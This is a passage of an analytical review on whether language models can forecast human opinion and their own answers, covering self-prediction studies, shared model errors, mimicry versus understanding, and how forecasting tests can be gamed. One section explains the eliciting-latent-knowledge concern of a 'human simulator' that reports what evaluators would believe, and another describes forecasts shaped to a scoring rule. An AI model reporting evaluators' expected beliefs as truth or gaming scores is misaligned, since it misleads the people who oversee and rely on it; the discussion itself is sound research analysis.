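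GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-32B, an open model, took turns as forecaster, predictor and extractor in a test of whether a model has special knowledge of its own forecasts. A model's result was about one percentage point better when it predicted its own forecasts instead of the other model's, and this difference was statistically significant in only two of six comparisons. Changing the extractor changed the result by 6 to 14 points.

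The direction of the main result is more reliable than its size. Predictions also fell below the baseline with three open models, but all the basketball predictors were fairly small, and larger ones might do better. A single reranker decided every match. The researchers chose its instructions by comparing its decisions with a language model's judgments of 2,000 pairs rather than with people's. The language model found only 34 matching pairs, only three of which matched a predicted crux to an extracted one, so nobody knows how often the reranker misses the matches that determine the overlap.

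The Metaculus half has further problems. GPT-5.4 never saw the search results that the forecasts relied on, such as news of the rival airline's restructuring. It also predicted a different model's forecasts, so this half does not test self-prediction. A second set of predictions changed the gap by about ten points.

### Cruxes that move a market

A question may matter a great deal to the outcome even if a model's forecasts never divide over it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find such questions, using Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

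They gave eight models 293 yes-or-no questions from the market, with up to ten news articles for each. For every question, a model had to name one crux that would be settled within a given 30-day window. Another model then searched the news to find out when that happened. The score depends on the market's average price over the 24 hours before that moment (p) and the 24 hours after it (p′):

score = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

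The unit is the bit, and a crux that nobody could settle scores zero. A move from 50% to 60% scores 0.029 bits.

| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | to about 57.5% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 | to about 55% |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to about 71% |

Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than a random moment. The hindsight figure is an unrealistic target because the largest price move in a month may come from news no one could have expected. Still, learning how the best model's cruxes had been settled improved other models' forecasts, reducing their average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176.

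Small differences in wording can change a crux's score greatly. One market was on whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The market moved when police made arrests, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when the price already reflected most of the news, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Other news arriving on the same day can also move the price. Because the value of a single crux depends on how the price would respond to either answer, and only one response can be observed, the researchers judge models only by their average scores.

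CruxBench tests whether a model can identify which events matter to an outcome, whereas Reber and colleagues test whether it can predict where its own forecasts will disagree. If all of a model's forecasts assume that Frontier has enough cash, cash is not a crux between them, but news that the money had run out would still move the market. CruxBench also doesn't require a model to identify what traders disagree about, because a price can move sharply on news they all interpret the same way.

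### Predicting one's own answers

Predicting a single answer is simpler than predicting a crux. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. They asked a model how it would respond to a prompt, such as the start of a sentence from Wikipedia. The model had to predict a property of its response, such as the second character, because it could have produced the whole response simply by responding to the prompt. It had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

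Untrained models did about as well as a forecaster who always gives the most common answer for that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data:

| Model to be predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
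|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being more capable. More training data did not help GPT-4o catch up, as its accuracy when predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. Afterwards, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

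The advantage was limited to short answers. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change their own answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time.

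Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its response internally and then read off the second character. That would explain why it fails on long responses, which it can't produce in a single internal pass. It would also mean that the model could predict its behaviour without a description of itself, just as a person can find out how she would answer a question by answering it silently. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue that this process doesn't show that the model monitors its own states, though they accept that it gives the model access that outsiders lack.

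### Is the advantage only a matter of similarity?

A model may also predict itself best because nothing resembles it more closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models. They measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point.

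Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's statements matched the other's probabilities, and a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. Binder and colleagues had compared models as different as Llama and GPT-4o. The two results are still compatible, because Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had found little self-knowledge without such training.

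Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage without fine-tuning. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of a response and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but a model that did well on one task often did poorly on another. The other models included different models from the same company and models from other companies, but no near-copies, so similarity could still explain some of the advantage.

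### "They will answer as I do"

The more alike two models are, the better each can predict the other by assuming it will give the same answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured how alike models are on a task with no correct answer. They had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance and kept the top fifth of each ranking. For comparison, they used 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes.

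Two people who both highlight early sentences will agree somewhat by accident, so the researchers subtract the overlap that they would expect from the position and length of the chosen sentences. These are the figures for a typical document, where each party chooses 14 of 70 sentences:

| Pair | Sentences in common | Expected from position and length | Excess, as a share of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
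| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 0.20 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agree unusually closely. The median agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, a little over twice the readers' figure, and the smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did. The comparison also favours agreement among the models, because the researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Treating both the same way halved the gap between the two pairs in the table. The models also all had the same instruction, while the readers had none.

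If Claude Opus 5 had to predict which sentences GPT-5.4 would choose and submitted its own choices, its excess agreement would be 0.203. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, its excess agreement with its first run was only 0.272, so Claude would reach about three-quarters of that score without knowing anything about GPT-5.4. The same strategy would work badly for predicting people, because no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did.

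Models also often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models had more similar errors, so a model that predicts others will give the same answer it does may be right more often as models improve.

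Not every model chooses the most popular wrong answer, however. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, each with nine wrong options. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100% depending on the question, so a good forecaster would have real differences to predict.

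Shared errors do not show why models agree. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. It lists similar training text, features of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. If the key is wrong, models that answer correctly can appear to share an error.

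Dawes thought students could use their own choices to predict their classmates', and a model that assumes other models will answer as it does is reasoning in much the same way. The assumption is sensible, and it is more accurate for models than for people. But a forecaster can apply it without knowing where another model differs, and identifying those differences is the part of the task that requires insight.

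### Removing the advantage of similarity

The natural baseline is a forecaster that submits its own answers as predictions of the other model's. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and agree on 80 of them. These are three ways that one could predict the other:

| Forecaster | Correct on the 80 where they agree | Correct on the 20 where they differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts its own answer | 80 | 0 | 80% |
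| Predicts the opposite of its own answer on a random fifth of questions | 64 | 4 | 68% |
| Can partly tell where the other model differs | 72 | 8 | 80% |

The first and third forecasters have the same total, but only the third's predictions contain any information about the other model. The third predicts a difference on 40% of the questions where the models differ and 10% of those where they agree. For the second forecaster, both rates are 20%. A fair test should therefore report accuracy separately for questions where the two models agree and questions where they differ.

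If the test used only questions on which the forecaster and the model it is predicting disagree, a forecaster that knew this could get a perfect score on yes-or-no questions by always predicting the opposite of its own answer. The test should mix these with questions on which the two models agree, without labelling either kind, and the researcher can separate them afterwards.

When a model forecasts how a panel of models will split, the corresponding baseline is the distribution of the forecaster's own answers over many attempts. The total variation distance between that distribution and the panel's shows how much of the forecast's accuracy could come solely from the forecaster's similarity to the panel.

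*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this separation can matter. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Over all questions, the other model's activity usually worked about as well. That doesn't establish that models have no special knowledge of themselves, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a classifier that detected one model's success would usually predict the other's.

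The researchers then scored the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for all three models. There was still no advantage on mathematics, perhaps because any model can detect how hard a problem is, while recall of a particular fact depends on a model's own training. Similar overlap between models could have hidden some self-knowledge in the experiment by Reber and colleagues, where each model's forecasts may have been divided on many of the same questions as the other's.

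## What separates competence from mimicry?

A forecaster can predict another model's answers by submitting its own, and people's answers by recalling old polls. On the mimicry view, an accurate forecast may never involve more than such shortcuts. Defenders of the competence view reply that these shortcuts fail on new questions, so a model that still forecasts well must have some working representation of the people answering.

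### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. Its programmers store a sensible reply for every conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. There are finitely many of these, because a person can type only so much in that time. When the judge writes something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block concluded that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, because it also matters how the system produces the behaviour. He did not claim that only one kind of mechanism could be intelligent. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised much the same objection to Turing's test in 1956.

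Nobody could build the full machine. If the judge chose among just 1,000 sentences at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would need 1,000²⁰ entries, or 10⁶⁰. A table for predicting opinion could be far smaller. With 10,000 poll questions and 100 groups, it would have a million entries and fit on a phone. Polling archives already hold much of the data.

Such a table fails on any question it doesn't contain. A slightly better machine would find the most similar stored question and copy its figures. For a question about executing terrorists, it might use the figures for executing murderers. This method would often work, and it is a more realistic alternative to understanding than Block's machine, because language models are good at judging which texts are alike.

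A human example of mimicry would be a pollster who has never studied physics but has to forecast how the public will answer a physics question. She knows from earlier surveys roughly how many people get such questions right, and that the rest usually choose whatever answer matches everyday experience. Her forecast may be excellent, although she knows far less physics than Harry Collins, who could at least discuss gravitational waves with the people who study them.

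The pollster understands the respondents but not the subject. Her knowledge carries over to science questions she has never seen, so she is not a mimic in the sense of someone whose knowledge stops at familiar cases. Her example shows that we can't infer knowledge of physics from a good forecast, but we may still be able to infer knowledge of people.

### Why an exam for people may not work on models

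Exams cover a tiny fraction of what a student should know, yet they work fairly well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so a single question can expose the mistake.

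The researchers put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept gives each relevant example a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A person who passes the keystone must therefore understand the concept. We can't conclude the same about a model unless models can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do. A model that passes the keystone but gets other cases wrong has what the researchers call potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades that look like real settlements.

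One study treated a correct definition as the key sign of understanding and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, the models then had to classify examples, write their own, or edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Afterwards, it correctly identified that the word did not rhyme.

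A separate experiment measured incoherence. A model wrote an example of a concept, or something that was deliberately not one, and then judged in a new conversation whether it was an example. Some of the results were:

| Model | Failure at classifying | Failure at writing | Failure at editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
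| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| All models tested | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The figures for classification and incoherence are double the actual error rates, because the researchers scaled them so that random guessing would score 1. The models misclassified about 28% of examples and gave inconsistent answers about 11% of the time.

In a third procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly on a standard exam, answered them, and graded the answers. One model worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it. The overall failure rate was 0.62, again on the doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer. But an ambiguous question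 could also produce a disagreement, so the bound holds only if the models' questions were clear.

The researchers attribute the failures partly to incoherence, but DeepSeek-R1 was almost perfectly consistent and still failed half the editing tasks. It may have had a stable but wrong idea of some concepts, as a confused student does. The study also lacks a human comparison group. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but did not measure how often people who can define sunk costs fail to recognise them. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates probably overstate the problem in current ones.

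The argument does not depend on the exact rates. Bryan Caplan assumed that someone who can speak convincingly for an opponent understands that opponent, which may be reasonable for people. Someone who knows that Democrats divide almost evenly over the death penalty can probably also imagine a Democrat on either side. Post-trained models often can't do the equivalent. GPT-4o's accuracy at stating a distribution of opinion was almost unrelated to its accuracy at simulating the people who hold those opinions. Describing a group correctly may therefore be evidence that a person understands it without being evidence that a model does.

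### What a new question demands

Suppose a government proposes to let 16-year-olds drive, but only in electric cars, and nobody has polled the public about it. A forecaster has to see that the proposal affects road safety, family budgets and pollution, and estimate how much parents, teenagers and people in the countryside care about each. A memorized percentage can't replace this reasoning. A similar poll about the driving age would help, but it would miss any effect the electric-car restriction has on people's opinions.

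One good forecast of this kind could be luck. But there are far more possible questions than a model could have stored results for, so a forecaster that is accurate across many unrelated questions must be using a more general representation of what people believe and value, and of how those beliefs and values bear on a question. The high correlation between SIMBENCH scores and general knowledge is consistent with this account, although a good memory could also explain it. For questions with a right answer, knowing the answer should also help, because a forecaster that knows it can recognize the popular mistake.

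This argument is strongest when the questions are unlike anything in the training data. Two studies come closer to that than ordinary polls do.

### A pandemic missing from the training data

GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, so it contained nothing about COVID-19. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used the model to find out whether anyone could have foreseen how the pandemic would divide Americans.

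The researchers had the model complete statements by a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a strong conservative who had voted for Donald Trump. Each prompt explained that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic and that one issue, such as compulsory masks, was controversial, then ended mid-sentence with a phrase such as "I believe this is a". The researchers collected 179,000 completions, 500 for each speaker on each of 179 wordings covering 49 issues. Software scored each completion by whether its meaning was closer to a phrase such as "good idea" or to its opposite. A forecast was correct if the gap between liberals and conservatives was in the same direction as in later surveys.

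The direction was correct in 84% of cases. The simulated liberals were more willing to wear masks and be vaccinated, and more supportive of lockdowns. The same method gave the right direction on 35 of 37 questions (95%) about issues already familiar in 2019, such as abortion and gun control, so accuracy fell only modestly on a subject that was new to the model.

Someone defending the mimicry view could reply that the 49 issues were not 49 separate tests, because liberals favoured the more cautious policy on most of them. A forecaster could have scored well by guessing this pattern once and applying it to every issue, while the opposite guess would have failed on almost all of them. The researchers' statistical tests, some of which allowed for related prompts, put the result well beyond chance, but if the correct forecasts all rested on one guess, no such test can make them count as dozens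 of independent successes.

Kozlowski and colleagues can partly answer this, because the guess was not easy in 2019. Psychologists had linked conservatism with fear of death, aversion to threats and disgust at contamination. Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and some liberals had long distrusted vaccines. A forecaster relying on that research could easily have predicted that conservatives would demand the lockdowns.

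The model's mistakes also suggest that it was not applying a single rule about caution. It wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more likely than liberals to call the virus dangerous and to favour requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants. Asked for reasons to fear the virus, its simulated conservatives tended to describe it as a foreign threat or a biological weapon, while many of the simulated liberals who were unafraid trusted science and government to cope. These reasons are coherent, even though the predictions were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not reveal how the model reached its answers, just as a person's explanation may not.

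Other results look less like reasoning. The simulated liberals were more supportive than the simulated conservatives of keeping schools open, but also of closing them and teaching online. The partisan gap on keeping businesses open reversed depending on whether the unfinished sentence began "I think" or "I believe that". People's opinions seldom depend on that choice of words, though nobody tested these pairs of wordings on people.

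The scoring was also lenient, since it counted only the direction of each gap. Predicting that liberals would lead conservatives by 2 points on masks would have scored the same as predicting 40. And the prompts revealed that each issue was controversial, which is part of what a model predicting disagreement should work out for itself.

Even after these deductions, the model extended what it had learned about American politics to an event it had never encountered. A table of old polls could not have done that, and copying the nearest poll, perhaps the one on Ebola, might have given the wrong direction. The study can't show whether the model had learned much more than a few broad themes, such as freedom versus safety and trust in institutions.

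### From climate change to guns

People's opinions on seemingly unrelated subjects are often correlated. A forecaster that only matched similar texts would miss these correlations. Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested GPT-4o on such correlations using new data from 376 US adults, who rated their agreement with 64 statements on a five-point scale. For example, agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society.

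For every pair of statements, the researchers told the model how someone had answered one and had it predict that person's answer to the other. They repeated this for all five possible answers and calculated the correlation the predictions implied. Across the 2,016 pairs, the implied correlations tracked the real ones closely (r = 0.80). Among pairs with little similarity in meaning, r was only slightly lower, at 0.77.

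GPT-4o greatly exaggerated the strength of the links. Real correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while most of those implied by its predictions were close to −1 or 1. Much of this exaggeration may come from the method. If the model predicts "somewhat disagree" for anyone who disagrees with the first statement, "somewhat agree" for anyone who agrees, and a neutral answer for anyone neutral, its predictions are cautious. But because there are only five of them, with no random variation, they imply a correlation of 0.95. Still, Bang and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when a newer model answered whole surveys, so the method is probably not the only cause.

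Ma and Powell then gave the model several of a real participant's answers and had it predict another. They compared it with a statistical model trained on the participants' own data, as an estimate of the best possible accuracy:

| Information about the participant | GPT-4o | Statistical model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the 8 most similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% | 29.4% |
| Answers to 8 dissimilar but related statements | 41.9% | 45.5% | 29.4% |

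In both rows, GPT-4o's improvement over chance was about 78% of the statistical model's. Similar wording made the task easier for both models, but GPT-4o did not depend on it. On the 14 statements where the dissimilar answers were more informative, GPT-4o also did slightly better with those answers, at 42.2% against 40.8%.

Copying from the nearest question cannot fully explain these results. The model could still be using another form of mimicry, in which it infers from a few answers whether someone is liberal or conservative and then predicts whatever that side usually says. A single stereotype would connect climate change with guns, abortion and many other issues, and relying on it too heavily would explain the exaggerated correlations. The statements also came from old Pew surveys, so the model's training data may have included a good deal about who agrees with them, although it could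 not have included these participants' answers.

A language model that infers a person's ideology from some answers and uses it to predict others has a crude understanding of people, which it can apply to questions it has not seen. This method would fail on people whose views do not fit one ideology. A comparison restricted to Democrats, or to links between opinions that cut across party, would show whether GPT-4o had learned anything more detailed, but Ma and Powell did not report one.

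### Good at the subject, poor at the people

A model can know a subject well without knowing how people answer questions about it, and vice versa. In the studies of schoolwork described earlier, strong models were poor at acting as weaker students, while models that were worse at mathematics mostly simulated students better.

Even the good simulations were better at matching pupils' success rates than their particular mistakes. Predicting how many pupils will get ½ + ⅓ wrong requires little more than knowing that fractions are hard, but predicting that many will write ⅖ requires knowing that they add the top and bottom numbers separately. A teacher who knows this can also guess what the same pupils will write for ¼ + ⅕, so predicting the particular mistake is better evidence of understanding than predicting the failure rate.

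Some questions in AI research have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two model-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

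The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers other than the two whose discussion produced the label. Random guessing on 92 choices would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of completing tasks independently.

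Models do know a fair amount about research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent carried out the work. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with well under half the computing power. Its advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and the two studies tested different models on different tasks. Still, doing research well and knowing what researchers will approve of seem to be separate skills.

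The human figure of 77% also needs careful interpretation. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and at medium or weak confidence they stayed near chance even afterwards. In the comments on the *TASTE* blog post, one of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to compare models with pairs of researchers who have talked. The researchers also scored well because their own opinions often matched, not because they predicted their colleagues' opinions, whereas the models had to predict the opinions of a community they do not belong to.

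### Saying what people would say

A perfect score on *TASTE* would show that a model can predict which proposals experts prefer, but not necessarily that it can identify good ones. If the model detected a flaw that all the experts had missed, it would score higher by ignoring the flaw. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, described a more serious version of this problem in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to tell people what it knows.

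The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. To choose its actions, the AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Its owners want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using whatever the AI has worked out internally. They train it on situations in which they can tell the answer themselves. Two very different reporters would then give the right answer every time:

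| Situation | Cameras show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| Thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The direct translator reports what the AI knows about the diamond, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and in those cases people can't supply the correct answer for training. The researchers worried that training might favour the human simulator, because predicting a person's judgement could be easier to learn than translating an unfamiliar internal representation.

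A human simulator needs to predict people well, which makes it suitable for forecasting opinion. But the accuracy of its forecasts is not a reason to trust its answers about the world. A model that correctly predicts that 70% of some group will name Sydney as Australia's capital might also answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital, if its training rewarded answers that pleased members of that group.

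A test can ask a model for both the correct answer and a prediction of what most people will say. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra and predicts that most people will say Sydney, it is clearly not just repeating the majority's answer. But the evaluator already knows that the answer is Canberra, so a model that simulated the evaluator would give the same pair of answers. On a question that nobody can check, such as which of two research programmes will succeed, a model could predict the public's view correctly and then present the evaluator's view as the truth.

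### One physics question, four forecasters

A question that invites a common misconception shows the limits of each kind of success. Suppose a girl throws a ball straight up. Ignoring air resistance, in which direction does the net force on the ball act while it is rising? The answer is down, because only gravity acts on the ball once it has left her hand. Many people will answer "up" because they believe that a moving object needs a force in the direction of its motion.

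Suppose a group of students splits 60/30/10 among the answers "up", "down" and "no force". Changing one phrase in the question would change the split. For a ball "at its highest point", students with the misconception see no motion and conclude that there is no force, so the split becomes 10/30/60. For a ball that is "falling", the misconception happens to give the right answer, and the split becomes 3/95/2.

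Four imaginary models forecast all three versions. The first solves the problem and expects 90% of students to do the same every time. The second answers "up" itself but predicts 60/30/10, and repeats those figures whatever the wording. The third knows the right answer and makes the same forecasts as the second. The fourth also knows the right answer, and predicts 60/30/10, then 15/35/50, then 5/90/5. These are their total variation distances from the students' answers:

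| Model | Own answer | "Still rising" | "At its highest point" | "Falling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | Down | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Predicts the crowd's error | Up | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Does both | Down | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Does both and predicts the shifts | Down | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On the original question, the last three models all make perfect forecasts. The second could have found its figures in a published test, and its own answer shows that it does not understand the physics. The third may only have stored two facts, the textbook answer and the usual result. Its forecasts for the other wordings show that it does not understand why students answer "up". It predicts that most of them will say an upward force acts on a falling ball, which hardly anyone believes.

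The fourth model has to represent the students' reasoning in some form, because no single percentage would produce the three different splits. But it may not have used correct physics to do so. A model with the same misconception as the students could make nearly the same forecasts by predicting that most students would give its own answer to each question and that a minority would always answer "down".

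Someone on the mimicry side would add that a model could have read about all three versions, because physics teachers have studied this mistake for decades and set questions about balls at every stage of their flight. Replacing the ball with a spacecraft drifting after its engine shuts off would make recall harder. Students with the same misconception should expect a forward force on the craft, and many would probably expect the craft to slow down.

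## How could the test be gamed, and what guards against it?

Moving the physics question from a ball to a spacecraft makes recall harder, but there are other ways to score well without understanding. A forecaster games the test when its score rises without a better understanding of the subject and the people. This can happen unintentionally, as when a developer has trained the model on old polls or a researcher tries thirty prompts and reports the best.

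### Recalling published results

Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or results in a model's training data, has probably already inflated some scores. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* counts a model as "worth" 100 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 100 people. On a question that divides a population 60/40, a model worth 23 respondents would typically miss by about 10 percentage points, and one worth 345 by less than 3. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes. The most likely reason is that it had memorised some of the General Social Survey's results.

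Recall does not fully explain the models' scores, though. On 250 poll questions from after their training, the sixteen models in the study were worth between 7 and 49 respondents, compared with 6 to 23 on the older surveys, and their ranking hardly changed. But the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

The 2026 test by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, cannot show whether the model recalled past poll results or inferred answers from each simulated person's politics. The simulated respondents did much better on frequently polled questions than on less familiar ones, which suggests recall. The worst miss, 12.8 points, was on whether people had heard about recent US military action in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. But Morris and colleagues point out that party, ideology and past vote account for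 over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, and they had given the model all three for every simulated person. The familiar questions were therefore also the ones that depend most on party.

A model that remembers a poll result can also use it to predict a later poll on the same question. On 44 questions that a weekly US poll repeated within five weeks, copying the earlier result was as accurate as surveying 286 respondents, while predictions from models that had not seen that result were only as accurate as surveying 18 to 86. Older results would be less useful.

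Asking a model what it remembers does little to show whether it has memorised the results. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, reports that models declined to reproduce published tables but could still have been adjusting memorised figures. Powdthavee and Geiger reasoned that memorised results would produce nearly exact predictions, but this check would miss a model that had memorised only an approximate figure, such as "about two-thirds" instead of "66%".

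### One stereotype for every question

Suppose a forecaster takes the national figure for any policy that conservatives like, adds 15 points for Republicans and subtracts 15 for Democrats. Pew found 66% support for the death penalty nationally, so the forecaster would predict 81% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats. The actual figures were 84% and 51%, so the prediction is very accurate even though the forecaster knows nothing about capital punishment except which position is conservative.

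Researchers have observed something like this in models, in a less pure form. According to Pew Research Center, studies have found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three open models people's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict the same people's answers to 14 others. The models were right 67% of the time about which party a person thought would best improve welfare, but only 23% of the time about where that person stood between independence from China and unification. The second question is harder because it has eleven possible answers, but a conventional statistical method was right about it 56% of the time.

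The stereotype can understate the differences between groups as well as exaggerate them. Smith and colleagues at Pew found that synthetic respondents exaggerate these differences, but Verasight's simulated Republicans were not conservative enough and its simulated Democrats were not liberal enough. The errors for the two parties were 11.7 and 13.8 points, about twice the error for the whole population. Verasight had the model give a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, which may have made its predictions less extreme. In either case, a fixed stereotype is recognisable because the predicted gap between the parties barely changes from one question to the next.

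### Forecasts shaped to the score

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.6 probability that 90% of a group supports a policy and a 0.4 probability that only 30% does. Her best forecast depends on the scoring rule:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error (points) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 | 1,440 |
| 66% | 28.8 | 864 |
| 30% | 36 | 2,160 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that 90% of a group supports a policy and a 40% chance that 30% does. If she is scored by absolute error, which is the same as total variation distance on a yes-or-no question, her best report is 90%, which leaves out the other possibility. If she is scored by squared error, her best report is the mean, 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66%. This is her probability that a randomly chosen member supports the policy, but she is certain that it is not the group's actual share. Neither number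 shows what she believes about the group. A researcher could instead ask her for a probability for each possible share and score her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. Her best strategy would then be to report 0.6 for the 90% share and 0.4 for the 30% share.

Any forecaster that knows the rule can shape its forecasts this way, and training a model on a score would make it more likely to do so. None of the studies above reports a model doing this deliberately.

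However, poor forecasts have scored well by accident, because a panel can lack whole categories of people and still have a low average error. Doudkin had panels of up to 500 simulated people tick every item that applied to them on real questionnaires. On a list of life events, no model's panel included anyone who had married, had a child or been a victim of crime. Among real respondents the shares were 3.7%, 2.5% and 3.9%, so predicting zero for all three gives an average error of only 3.4 points.

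### Choosing the prompt that scores best

A researcher who tries many prompts on the same data will find one that does well partly by luck. If twenty prompts are equally good and chance varies each one's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring prompt will look about 3.7 points better than it is.

Tuning a model and prompt to one question can also make them worse at predicting answers to another. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) compared four combinations of model and prompt on three political questions. A different combination was most accurate on each question, and the one that best predicted people's vote for Congress was the worst at predicting approval of President Trump.

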